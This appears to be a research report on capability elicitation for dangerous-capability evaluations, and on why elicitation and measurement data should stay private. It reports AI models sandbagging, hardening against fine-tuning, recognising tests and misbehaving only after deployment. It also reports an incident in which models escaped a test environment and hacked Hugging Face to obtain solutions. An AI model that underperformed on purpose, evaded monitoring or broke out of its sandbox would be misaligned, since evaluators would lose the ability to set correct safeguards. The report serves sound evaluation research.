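# Private evaluation data as a security assumption in capability elicitation

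## What is capability elicitation, and why would an evaluator keep its data private?

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. An evaluator may do this by wording the request well, giving the model tools, or training it a little further. Elicitation matters most for dangerous-capability evaluations, which AI companies and government institutes run to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Companies use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a score that is too low can lead them to release a dangerous model with too little protection.

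A low score can mean that the model can't do the task, or that it can and the test failed to bring that out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that the company published with the model, includes an example from a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological threat. Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the baseline. The higher figure is a deliberately generous upper bound.

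Refusals are easy to see in a model's answers. But rescoring the answers can't reveal an ability that stayed hidden because the evaluator's prompt didn't suit the model, or because the model underperformed on purpose and gave wrong answers that look like honest mistakes.

### Bringing an ability out

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines three terms. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, an evaluator testing word translation may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from anyone who doesn't know a prompt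 that works, so a developer may know about an ability that remains hidden from an auditor. Prompting can rarely show that a model lacks an ability, since a prompt that nobody has tried might still succeed.

This is why evaluators are interested in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. In fine-tuning on demonstrations, each example pairs a task with a good answer, and the training makes the model more likely to give answers of that kind. The evaluator needs a person or a stronger model to write those answers.

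Reinforcement learning doesn't need written answers. The model attempts each task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This suits tasks where the evaluator can recognise a good answer but can't produce one. However, training can only reward what the model tries, so it may not elicit an ability that never appears in any attempt.

*Sandbagging* is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. A developer could train a model to sandbag so that it gets past an auditor (Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions), or a sufficiently capable model could do it as a strategy of its own. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability to avoid restrictions from holding back effort on safety work such as security review. The evaluator here is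 concerned with hidden dangerous abilities.

To test whether an elicitation method works against sandbagging, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know, so they build one. A model built with a known flaw for testing methods is called a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology.

The standard model organism for sandbagging is the *password-locked model*, which shows an ability only when its prompt contains a set password. Greenblatt and colleagues make one by training a model on prompts with the password, paired with strong answers, and similar prompts without it, paired with a much weaker model's answers. They then try to recover the ability without using the password, and the score with the password shows how much there was to recover.

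A password-locked model is an imperfect stand-in for one that sandbags because of its own goals or reasoning. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) caution in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the password-locked model may be easier to unlock. But it lets researchers check their conclusions against a known answer, which they can't do when a commercial model gets a suspicious score.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out four conditions under which fine-tuning should defeat sandbagging. A model that would sandbag on the test tasks must also sandbag on the training tasks, the training must penalise those poor answers, the penalty must remove the behaviour, and the improvement must carry over to the test. Any of these conditions can fail, but when they all hold, the evaluator doesn't need to know why the model was underperforming, or even whether it was.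 *The Elicitation Game*, which compares several elicitation methods on model organisms, recommends fine-tuning wherever possible. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning brought out the abilities of the paper's most resistant model.

### Two sets of private examples

Suppose an outside evaluator has written 400 tasks in a dangerous field and shown them to nobody. It splits them at random into an *elicitation set* of 200, for fine-tuning the model, and a *measurement set* of 200, used only for scoring. The model can solve 80% of such tasks at its best, but it solves 20% when the evaluator simply asks it to.

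The evaluator first tests the model as it arrived, and the model solves about 40 of the 200 measurement tasks. The evaluator then fine-tunes a copy of the model on the 200 elicitation tasks, each with a correct solution, and tests the copy on the same measurement tasks. If the elicitation works fully, the copy solves about 160. Chance in which tasks ended up in the measurement set could explain little of this increase of 60 percentage points, because the 95% margin on either score is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 5.5 percentage points.

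A jump like that doesn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, and it can be hard to tell whether training has revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. The difference may not matter much for a decision about safeguards, since a small amount of training gets the model to 80% either way.

A score that stays at 20% is harder to interpret. The model may be unable to do the tasks, or the fine-tuning may have failed, in which case the evaluator has learned nothing about the model's limits. The low score is reassuring only if the evaluator has good reason to think the training would have brought out the ability if the model had it, and the privacy of the data is part of that reason.

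Keeping the two sets apart is ordinary good practice, because a model trained on the measurement tasks could score well by remembering their solutions. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise reserve separate portions of each dataset for elicitation (30% of the problems) and validation (20%). Keeping both sets from the developer is a further step, taken for different reasons.

The measurement set has to stay private because its 200 tasks are meant to represent all tasks of that kind. If they are in the model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers, which would make its score too high. A developer that wanted a low score could instead train the model to fail on those particular tasks. In both cases, the score would no longer show how well the model does on that kind of task in general.

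If a developer has seen the elicitation set, fine-tuning on it may do nothing. The argument for fine-tuning assumes that the model underperforms on the training tasks, but the developer could train it to solve exactly those 200 tasks and keep underperforming everywhere else. The evaluator's demonstrations would then have little effect. Training would appear to run normally and the score would stay near 20%, even if the measurement set were still secret.

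It would take experiments to find out whether a developer could do this with a real model, but some evidence supports the worry. Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning their models on tasks where they were not sandbagging did not restore performance on the tasks where they were.

### The parties, and who mustn't see the data

The three parties to such a test are the *model*, the *developer* that trained it, and the *evaluator* that tests it for dangerous abilities. Research papers often borrow terms from security exercises and call the evaluator the defender or the blue team, while a red team plays the developer's part. In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, for example, the red team prepared five models, some sandbagging and the rest harmless decoys, and the blue team had to tell them apart without knowing how the red team had trained them.

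Outside such exercises, the evaluator and the developer are often the same company, so "private" has a weaker meaning. OpenAI describes the 60-question biology test above as uncontaminated because the company wrote it with an outside partner, Gryphon Scientific, and never published it. That keeps the questions out of training data collected from the internet, but OpenAI still has them. Hiding data only from the model protects against accidents, such as a test question slipping into a training set. The evaluator with 400 tasks also wants protection against a developer that would use the questions if it had them, which is a much stronger demand and requires hiding the data from the developer too.

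Hiding data from the model can also be difficult now that models use tools and network connections. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI reported, in which models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's solutions. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes a much smaller leak. The evaluators had not told the model how many correct answers each protein-binding question had, but some interim versions inferred this from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true".

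### Who runs these tests, and do they fine-tune?

Developers run most of these evaluations themselves. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, and that external evaluators also tested various versions of the model. Governments run evaluations too. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff led the auditing game, evaluates frontier models to inform officials and the public.

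For fine-tuning, developers mostly report making a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training to refuse, rather than training the model on the dangerous task itself. Anthropic used such a version for much of its biological and chemical testing because the ordinary model's refusals lowered its scores, and OpenAI reports helpful-only results on its most advanced biology tests. This method deals with refusals fairly well, although Anthropic's helpful-only model still occasionally refused or underperformed. It is less effective against sandbagging, because a model might sandbag only on the few tasks that matter most strategically, as Redwood Research points out, and general training in helpfulness could easily fail to change that.

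Anthropic checked separately for sandbagging in what it calls a lightweight audit of 800 transcripts from its biological, chemical and cybersecurity tests. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This is decent evidence against a model that reasons openly about holding back, but weaker evidence against one that underperforms silently. In the auditing game, for example, reading transcripts failed to expose models that the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that it could underperform on evaluations without being detected.

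OpenAI used tools and prompting where relevant in Astra's capability tests. It calls the resulting scores a lower bound and notes that more prompting or fine-tuning could bring out more capability. The company has gone further at least once. Before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. On one long-answer biology test, the release version had scored zero because it refused to comply. The retrained version beat the human experts, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had got better at biology.

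Their cybersecurity work split its data in the same way as the 400-task example. They trained on high-school, collegiate and uncategorised hacking challenges, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop, and held back the professional-level challenges for the final score. But the challenges came from public competitions and the developer was also the evaluator, so the split protected the final score only against contamination from the fine-tuning run.

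Elsewhere, little is documented about elicitation methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table covering eight developers, lists helpful-only variants for Anthropic, helpful-only variants and other custom training for OpenAI, and tools, prompting and repeated attempts for Google DeepMind. It reports no mention of elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for state-of-the-art elicitation and gives fine-tuning as an example.

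An outside evaluator has the more basic problem of getting permission to train the model. In its summary of the game, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute says the methods that showed promise, including fine-tuning, need deeper access than external evaluators often get.

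## What exactly must stay secret, and from whom?

Suppose the outside evaluator with 400 tasks does get permission to train the model. The developer first trains the model and hands it over, knowing part of the evaluator's plan. The evaluator draws its elicitation set only after the handover, then fine-tunes the model and scores it. The developer can't change the model after handing it over, so any attempt to influence the score must rely on what it knew beforehand.

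The most important preparation here is *hardening*, which means training a model in advance so that later fine-tuning changes it less. Experiments must determine how well hardening works, but for now we assume only that it works to some extent. Hardening takes effort and can damage the model, so a developer that wants a low score would prefer to harden only against the training the evaluator will actually do, and knowing the evaluator's plan lets it do so.

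The *value of secrecy* for a fact is how much the measured score drops when the developer learns it. If S(K) is the expected score when the developer knows K and prepares accordingly, the value of hiding a further fact f is S(K) − S(K and f). For example, if the model scores 80% when the developer hasn't seen the elicitation set and 20% when it has, hiding the set is worth 60 percentage points. If the value is close to zero, publishing the fact would barely lower the score.

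The value of keeping a fact secret depends on the situation. Hiding the exact examples helps little if the developer has already hardened its model against every example of that kind, and it doesn't help at all if the developer wouldn't use them anyway.

### Four levels of secrecy

The developer may know nothing about the plan, the protocol, the kind of data, or the exact examples.

A developer that hasn't seen the evaluation data can still train its model to underperform. In the auditing game, the red team trained a model called Cedar to imitate a weaker model on school maths problems, chat logs and web text. Taylor and colleagues report that Cedar then underperformed on many of the game's tests, although the red team had used no data from those tests. Secrecy therefore can't prevent sandbagging, but it can make it harder for the developer to protect the sandbagging against fine-tuning.

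The protocol covers the training method, the number of steps, the learning rate and the prompts. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) gives a formal account of hardening that shows why these details matter. The paper addresses a different problem, in which a developer tries to stop criminals from retraining its model, so the attacker is the one doing the fine-tuning. It calls resistance strong if no amount of training on harmful examples pushes the model past a set threshold of harmfulness, and weak if getting there takes more steps than the attacker can afford. If an evaluator's budget is public, say 500 steps, weak resistance would be enough to fool the evaluator, because the model would only have to resist for those 500 steps.

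The same paper assumes that whoever does the hardening won't have the examples that the other side will train on, so the hardening has to generalise. In-domain generalisation means that hardening on some toxic text also protects against training on different toxic text. Cross-domain generalisation means that it also protects against training on other kinds of data, such as answers to harmful questions. A developer that has the exact examples needs neither, one that knows only the kind of data needs in-domain generalisation, and one that doesn't know the kind needs cross-domain generalisation. The paper leaves open how much cross-domain generalisation is realistic to expect.

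These levels don't have to come in order. The red team in the auditing game picked the evaluation tasks itself, so it knew the kind of data well. But the researchers decided to allow fine-tuning only after the game's first phase, when the red team had already fixed its models. They also barred the red team from training its models against detectors that read a model's internal activity, to represent an evaluator that had held those methods back. So I would be cautious about applying the game's results to a developer that expects fine-tuning and prepares for it.

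### Which part of the plan is a key?

Cryptographers settled long ago which secrets a system should depend on. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, the second of which is known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Petitcolas, in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, states that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. A key is a short piece of information that both ends share, and an army that loses one can replace it far more easily than its whole cipher system. The introduction to a reprint of the original article, *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, points out that people often forget the part about replacing keys, which comes in the third requirement.

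In an elicitation plan, a good key is one that the evaluator can replace easily and that still protects the test when the developer knows everything else.

The protocol is a poor candidate for secrecy. Changing the learning rate is easy, but the range of sensible settings is limited, and a developer could prepare for all of it. Keeping the protocol secret also makes it harder for outsiders to find its flaws. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends that researchers test any hardening method with adaptive attacks, designed by someone who knows how the method works. An evaluator could likewise give its own protocol to a red team before relying on it.

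The exact examples look more like a key, since the evaluator can replace one set of 200 with another. But replacing them is expensive if experts have to write the new set. And if hardening generalises within a kind of data, 200 new examples of the same kind are no better than the 200 that leaked.

Changing the kind of data would avoid that problem, but only a few kinds make sense for any particular danger, and a competent developer could probably list most of them.

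That leaves the random choice among the kinds. The evaluator could publish its protocol, its list of kinds and even the odds of choosing each one, and hide only the outcome of the draw. If it already has data of every kind, it can draw again for the next model without collecting more. It can also draw after the handover, so that there is no outcome to steal while the developer could still use it. The draw is a very weak key by cryptographic standards, since choosing three kinds out of ten has only 120 possible outcomes, and the developer can benefit from a guess that is only partly right.

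### Announcing the odds and hiding the draw

Game theorists have studied this arrangement since the Cold War as *inspection games*. In these games, an inspector with limited resources checks whether an inspectee is meeting legal obligations that it has an incentive to violate (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*). Applications include arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that even the simplest inspection game has no stable outcome in which both sides make a fixed choice. If the inspector is sure to come, the inspectee obeys, which makes the inspection a waste of effort. If the inspector then decides not to come, the inspectee violates. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, both use a *mixed strategy*, meaning that they choose at random with particular probabilities.

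An inspector can also announce its probabilities in advance and commit to them. Von Stengel imagines it using a "roulette wheel" whose odds others can verify. This makes the game a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, in which the follower knows the inspector's strategy, the odds, before choosing its own, but doesn't know where the wheel will stop.

Announcing the odds of inspection can help the inspector, as a small case of von Stengel's model shows. An inspector has one inspection to use over two days, and the inspectee will violate at most once. If a violation goes undetected, the inspector loses 1 and the inspectee gains 1. If it is detected, the inspector loses 0.5, because deterrence has failed, and the inspectee loses 1. Under the model's formulas, the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability 1/3. If the two sides choose simultaneously, the inspectee violates on the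 first day with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. If the inspector publicly commits to the same odds, the inspectee obeys on the first day and violates on the second only if the inspection has already been used, so the inspector's expected loss falls to 1/3.

The gain comes from avoiding violations that end in detection, which are bad for both sides. An evaluator could hope for a similar gain if a developer caught hardening its model faced a serious penalty. Without one, the two sides' interests may be directly opposed, with every point one side gains on the score lost by the other. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that the standard solutions for leader-follower play and simultaneous play agree in such zero-sum games. Announcing the best odds then neither helps nor harms the evaluator, who can therefore follow Kerckhoffs's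 principle.

Security forces have used leader-follower models. Korzhyk and colleagues describe one system that schedules checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs at Los Angeles International Airport, and another that assigns US air marshals to flights. Both assume that attackers watch long enough to learn the odds, which isn't always realistic. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) gives the example of plainclothes police, whose patrols an attacker can't observe. For a broad class of security games, Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's best strategy against an attacker who observes the odds is also an equilibrium strategy against one who doesn't, so the defender needn't know which it faces. The result can fail when an attacker can hit several targets at once, which is closer to the position of a developer that hardens against several kinds of data.

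Committing to a lottery is harder for an evaluator than for an airport. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual justification for assuming that a defender can do so, which is that it chooses every day and can therefore build a reputation for particular odds. An evaluator that tests a handful of models a year leaves too short a record for that and would need another way to prove that its draw was random.

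Publishing the odds is also different from publishing the resulting plan. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an auditor that adds noise to the statistics it publishes about an AI system's failures. The auditor divides its follow-up work and a privacy budget, which limits how much each statistic can reveal. The developer sees both allocations and shifts its own safety efforts in response. An auditor whose plan is visible in this way has to account for the developer's reaction when designing it.

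### Ten kinds of data

An example shows how much hiding the draw helps the evaluator. Suppose there are ten kinds of elicitation data, and the developer has the resources to harden its model against seven. Fine-tuning on any of the other three raises the model's score to 80%, its true ability, while fine-tuning on a hardened kind leaves it at 20%. The evaluator trains three copies of the model, each on a different kind, and keeps the highest score.

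If the developer knows which three kinds the evaluator will use, it hardens against all of them and the score is 20%. If the choice is secret and random, the score is 20% only when all three kinds are among the seven the developer hardened against. There are 120 ways to choose three kinds from ten and 35 ways to choose three from those seven, so the probability that at least one kind is unhardened is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. The expected score is then 0.708 × 80% + 0.292 × 20% = 62.5%, so secrecy raises it by 42.5 percentage points.

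The evaluator gets this expected score whichever seven kinds the developer picks, so it can safely publish the odds. The developer must keep its choice secret, because an evaluator that found out which kinds were hardened could train a single copy on one of the others and score 80%.

The expected score can make the test sound better than it is. No single test gives 62.5%. The evaluator sees 80% about 71% of the time, and otherwise it sees a reassuring 20% that is completely wrong. It can reduce that risk by training on more kinds:

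| Kinds used | Expected score, choice secret | Score, choice known | Value of secrecy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 20% | 18 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 20% | 42.5 |
| 5 | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| 7 | 79.5% | 20% | 59.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

With eight kinds, the developer can't cover them all, and the score is 80% whether or not the developer knows the evaluator's choice. Breadth can therefore replace secrecy, but only once the evaluator reaches eight kinds. Up to seven, secrecy becomes more valuable as the evaluator adds kinds, because a developer that knows the choice can still defeat every run, so an evaluator that can't reach eight still depends completely on secrecy.

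A partial leak lowers the score only partway if the evaluator didn't choose the kinds as a fixed group. If the developer learns one of the three kinds, it hardens against that one and six of the other nine, and the expected score falls from 62.5% to 55%. If it learns two, the expected score falls to 42.5%. But if the evaluator always uses the same kinds together, learning one reveals the rest, and the score falls to 20%.

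Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, found the same effect in a game with two guards and four targets. The defender's expected payoff is 0 if nothing leaks. If the attacker can see whether one particular target is guarded, and the guards always protect one of the same two pairs of targets, the payoff falls to −4/3, because that observation reveals where both guards are. The best plan for this leak always guards the visible target, so that looking at it reveals nothing, and randomises where the second guard goes. Its payoff is −1/3.

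The ten-kinds result depends heavily on the assumption that hardening works only against the kinds the developer chose. If hardening against seven kinds carried over to just one more, eight known kinds would again give 20%, and the evaluator would need nine. If it carried over to all ten, neither breadth nor secrecy would help.

There is some evidence for carry-over, but it comes from models that nobody had hardened. When Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models in some domains, the models also underperformed in domains that the locking hadn't covered, and fine-tuning on examples from those new domains wasn't very effective. Elicitation can carry over too. Training on one of the locked domains usually restored performance in the others, even when each had its own password. The example treats every kind as separate, so it may be too pessimistic about how much a single good run can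 reveal.

### Three threats

So far this report has treated the developer as an opponent that wants a low score. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that developers may have an incentive to make their systems look less capable on dangerous-capability tests. Other industries have plenty of precedents. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions smartphones that boosted their performance during common benchmarks, and HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a firmware update. HP had programmed a delay of several months to make the change harder to detect.

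A developer of this sort can read everything the evaluator has published, remember earlier tests and employ people to guess the rest. It is the most demanding threat because it can use what it learns to change the model's weights. The evaluator has to hide the draw and the examples from the developer as well as the model, and should assume that the developer knows the protocol. Research on password-locked models offers limited reassurance. Greenblatt and colleagues state that their work doesn't model developers who deliberately hide abilities from auditors, and who might also build models designed to thwart fine-tuning. The auditing game comes closer to this case because its red team trained the model directly to sandbag, as a malicious developer would.

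An honest developer may instead have an untrustworthy model. The developer can then hold the elicitation set, and even help write it, as long as it keeps the set from the model. The model can use only what its training data contained and what it can infer during the test. It can't redesign its own weights before the handover, but it may be able to recognise a test and change its behaviour in response.

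Kovařík and colleagues use a simple game to show how much this recognition matters. A company gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it detects no deliberately insecure code, uses the assistant 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant that can recognise the tests passes them all and misbehaves afterwards, but one that can't has to misbehave at the same rate in both settings. If it gains only from misbehaving after deployment, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate it has a 37% chance of passing, after which it would insert about ten vulnerabilities. Hiding what the tests look like therefore catches more bad models and limits the damage from the ones that pass.

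But the assistant can escape this constraint if it can tell for certain that some real tasks are not tests. It can then misbehave only on those, and adding more tests won't prevent this. The game is about misbehaviour, but a model that sandbags faces a similar choice about when to show its ability.

Keeping examples out of the training data addresses only part of this threat. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a model trained on much of the internet might recognise a benchmark by inference from other data. The protocol can also reveal the test. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models can reason explicitly about resisting reinforcement learning when they have enough information about their training context, although fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovered the abilities of models built to resist. A model that sandbags selectively may not need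 to recognise anything. Redwood Research imagines an evaluator splitting ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on the task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, the training does not address the sandbagging.

Finally, a developer may train on similar data by accident. Nobody involved knows the plan or wants a particular score, but public copies of the tasks, or very similar tasks, may end up in the training data. If memorised answers inflate the score, the error is at least on the side of caution. An accidentally low score is more dangerous. Taylor and colleagues warn that developers could cause sandbagging by mistake, for example through shallow attempts to remove dangerous knowledge, or through training that stops a model from refusing openly but leaves it underperforming quietly.

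Keeping the examples off the internet is enough to prevent most accidental copying, and the evaluator does not need to hide them from the developer's staff. Sharing the examples with the staff may be better, because they can then search the training data for matches.

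## How much private data does it take to bring out a hidden ability?

The ten-kinds example assumed that fine-tuning brings a model up to its true ability as long as the developer hasn't prepared for that data. Three studies have tried fine-tuning models that researchers had trained to underperform. On many tasks, very little data, sometimes a single worked solution, was enough to bring out the hidden ability. But nobody had prepared these models for the fine-tuning, so the results are much better evidence about how much data is needed than about whether it must be secret.

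### A handful of demonstrations

This line of work began with the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues. They locked models of about 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, on four main tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. For most tasks, the weak answers used in training came from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. Most of the prompts paired with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn the right one rather than react to any odd sentence.

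On the three tasks that need a long written answer, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a letter gives the model much less to learn from than a whole solution does and is easier to memorise.

Training can be long even with only one demonstration. The researchers went over a single example between 256 and 1,024 times and kept the stopping point with the best average test score.

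The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below its own score with the password, however many examples it saw. An evaluator whose demonstrations are worse than the model's best hidden performance could therefore get a respectable score that still far understates the model's ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

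In maths, 512 examples from one area unlocked ability across the whole subject as well as a full mixture of areas did. On MMLU, how well unlocking carried over varied by subject.

If nobody can write good answers, an evaluator can try reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code critiques. It worked much less well on maths, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at maths that there were few correct attempts to reward. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, the method had no good attempts to reward. A little fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations beforehand often helped.

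The researchers had added these locks to finished models, which might explain why they were easy to remove. To check this, they trained tiny models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total was still small.

### Can an evaluator avoid fine-tuning?

Prompting takes fewer resources than fine-tuning and doesn't require permission to train the model. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They used programming problems and multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction. They built ordinary password-locked models, as well as more resistant ones made with circuit breaking, a form of retraining that pushes a model's internal representations away from their original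 values.

On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both types of model, but steering failed. The prompting methods included showing the model solved examples and writing the first words of its answer, and combining methods generally worked better. Recovering programming ability was much harder. Only two methods worked on the circuit-broken models: fine-tuning on solutions, and anti-refusal training, which trains a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

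Steering has improved since then. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) edited a model's internal activity at a single layer. On models without circuit breaking, this restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. On circuit-broken models, it failed at every layer. A second method, which replays the internal traces that a password leaves, worked on the circuit-broken models too.

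These edits need no demonstrations, but they do require knowing what makes the model answer honestly, which an outside evaluator may not know. To calculate the single-layer edit, the researchers compared each model's activity on 40 questions when it was answering honestly and when it was sandbagging. An evaluator who doesn't know what triggers honest answers can't make that comparison, so fine-tuning on good answers is still the more practical option for a model suspected of sandbagging.

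### One demonstration in a blind test

In both of those studies, the researchers knew which models were hiding something, but the blue team in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game did not. Two of the game's five models were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed broadly, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges that required tools. The red team had built both from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and trained them to imitate an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The three harmless models also had features that might look suspicious.

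The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the models without being able to train them, then another 80 hours when training was allowed. At the end of each phase, it estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. The table gives these estimates.

| Model | What it really was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
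| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless 8-billion-parameter model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team got only Oak right and wrote that Cedar was the one model it would be confident deploying. In the second phase, it got Cedar and Maple right but changed its correct answer on Oak.

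The rules allowed up to sixteen demonstrations per test, but the blue team used only one, a transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus, solving a task that the suspect model had struggled with. The team expected a single example to reveal sandbagging without improving the harmless models much. As in the earlier experiments, it trained on the example many times and kept the version that scored best.

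Training on one correct demonstration worked very well on Cedar, whose scores rose above the level it reached with its password. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. One correct demonstration was therefore enough to restore full performance in both sandbagging models, though the two had the same parent.

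The harmless models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so the team continued to believe it was sandbagging. The small Llama the team used as a trusted reference gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always responded the same way and a model could replay the moves from the demonstration.

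Training on something other than the test was less reliable. Training Cedar on one demonstration from GPQA Diamond raised its score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 points at tic-tac-toe, but training Oak on other tests barely raised its hacking score. Anti-refusal training failed on both sandbagging models. They almost stopped refusing harmful requests, but their test scores mostly got worse.

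That seems to contradict *The Elicitation Game*, where anti-refusal training was one of the two methods that worked on the hardest models. Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier studies often used anti-refusal examples much closer to the tests. If so, some of the earlier success came from training on data similar to the tests, and removing refusals wasn't enough by itself.

### Uncovered or newly taught?

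Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so the lock doesn't account for about 22 of the points the demonstration added. Perhaps the original Llama had never performed at its best on these challenges, or the training taught the model something, but we can't tell which from a final score.

Even if a model underperformed before the training, it may not have been sandbagging. Taylor and Bloom, in a commentary on the game, argue that a password-locked model has the same structure as a harmless model that nobody has prompted well, because some change to the input improves the performance of either. Oak's "password" was the indentation in its list of tools. Two spaces unlocked the ability, and the usual four hid it. A harmless model could plausibly be sensitive to such a detail too.

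Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, say that training elicits an ability if it makes the model more likely to give an answer it could already produce in a realistic number of attempts. Training creates an ability if the model could not previously have produced the answer in that many attempts.

Their mathematics shows why elicitation can look like learning. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards correct answers with 1 and wrong answers with 0, and a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its original behaviour. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A model that was right once in a thousand attempts before training would then be right about 96% of the time, even though it could already find the answer. If it had been right only once in a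 billion attempts, it would still almost always fail.

This suggests a simple check: sampling many answers before training to see whether any are correct. The check works reasonably well for an honest model, but a sandbagging model could fail every attempt, and its hidden ability would then be misclassified as new.

Another approach is to measure how much the model had to learn. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure the model's surprise at each correct answer as −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that answer. They add up this surprise over the training examples, measuring each one when the model first sees it. They then subtract the total surprise the trained model would have on the same number of new examples. The difference is the *excess description length*, roughly the amount of generally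 useful information the model absorbed.

Suppose two models start out guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and both improve to 0.2 bits after 200 training examples. The first model already knew the subject and needed only one example to learn what the evaluator wanted. Its total loss on the first pass through the examples is 2 + 199 × 0.2 = 41.8 bits. Subtracting the loss at its final performance, 200 × 0.2 = 40 bits, leaves 1.8 bits. The second model learned steadily, with an average loss of 1.1 bits per example, so the same calculation gives 220 − 40 = 180 bits. The second model absorbed a hundred times as much information as the first, even though both started and finished with the same performance.

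Donoway and colleagues explain that one example can have a large effect because it can show which of the model's existing abilities the task calls for. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one demonstration shows which kind of reply is wanted. The researchers also warn that a quick early improvement may only mean that the model has learned the answer format, so they recommend measuring improvement only on the words that contain the answer.

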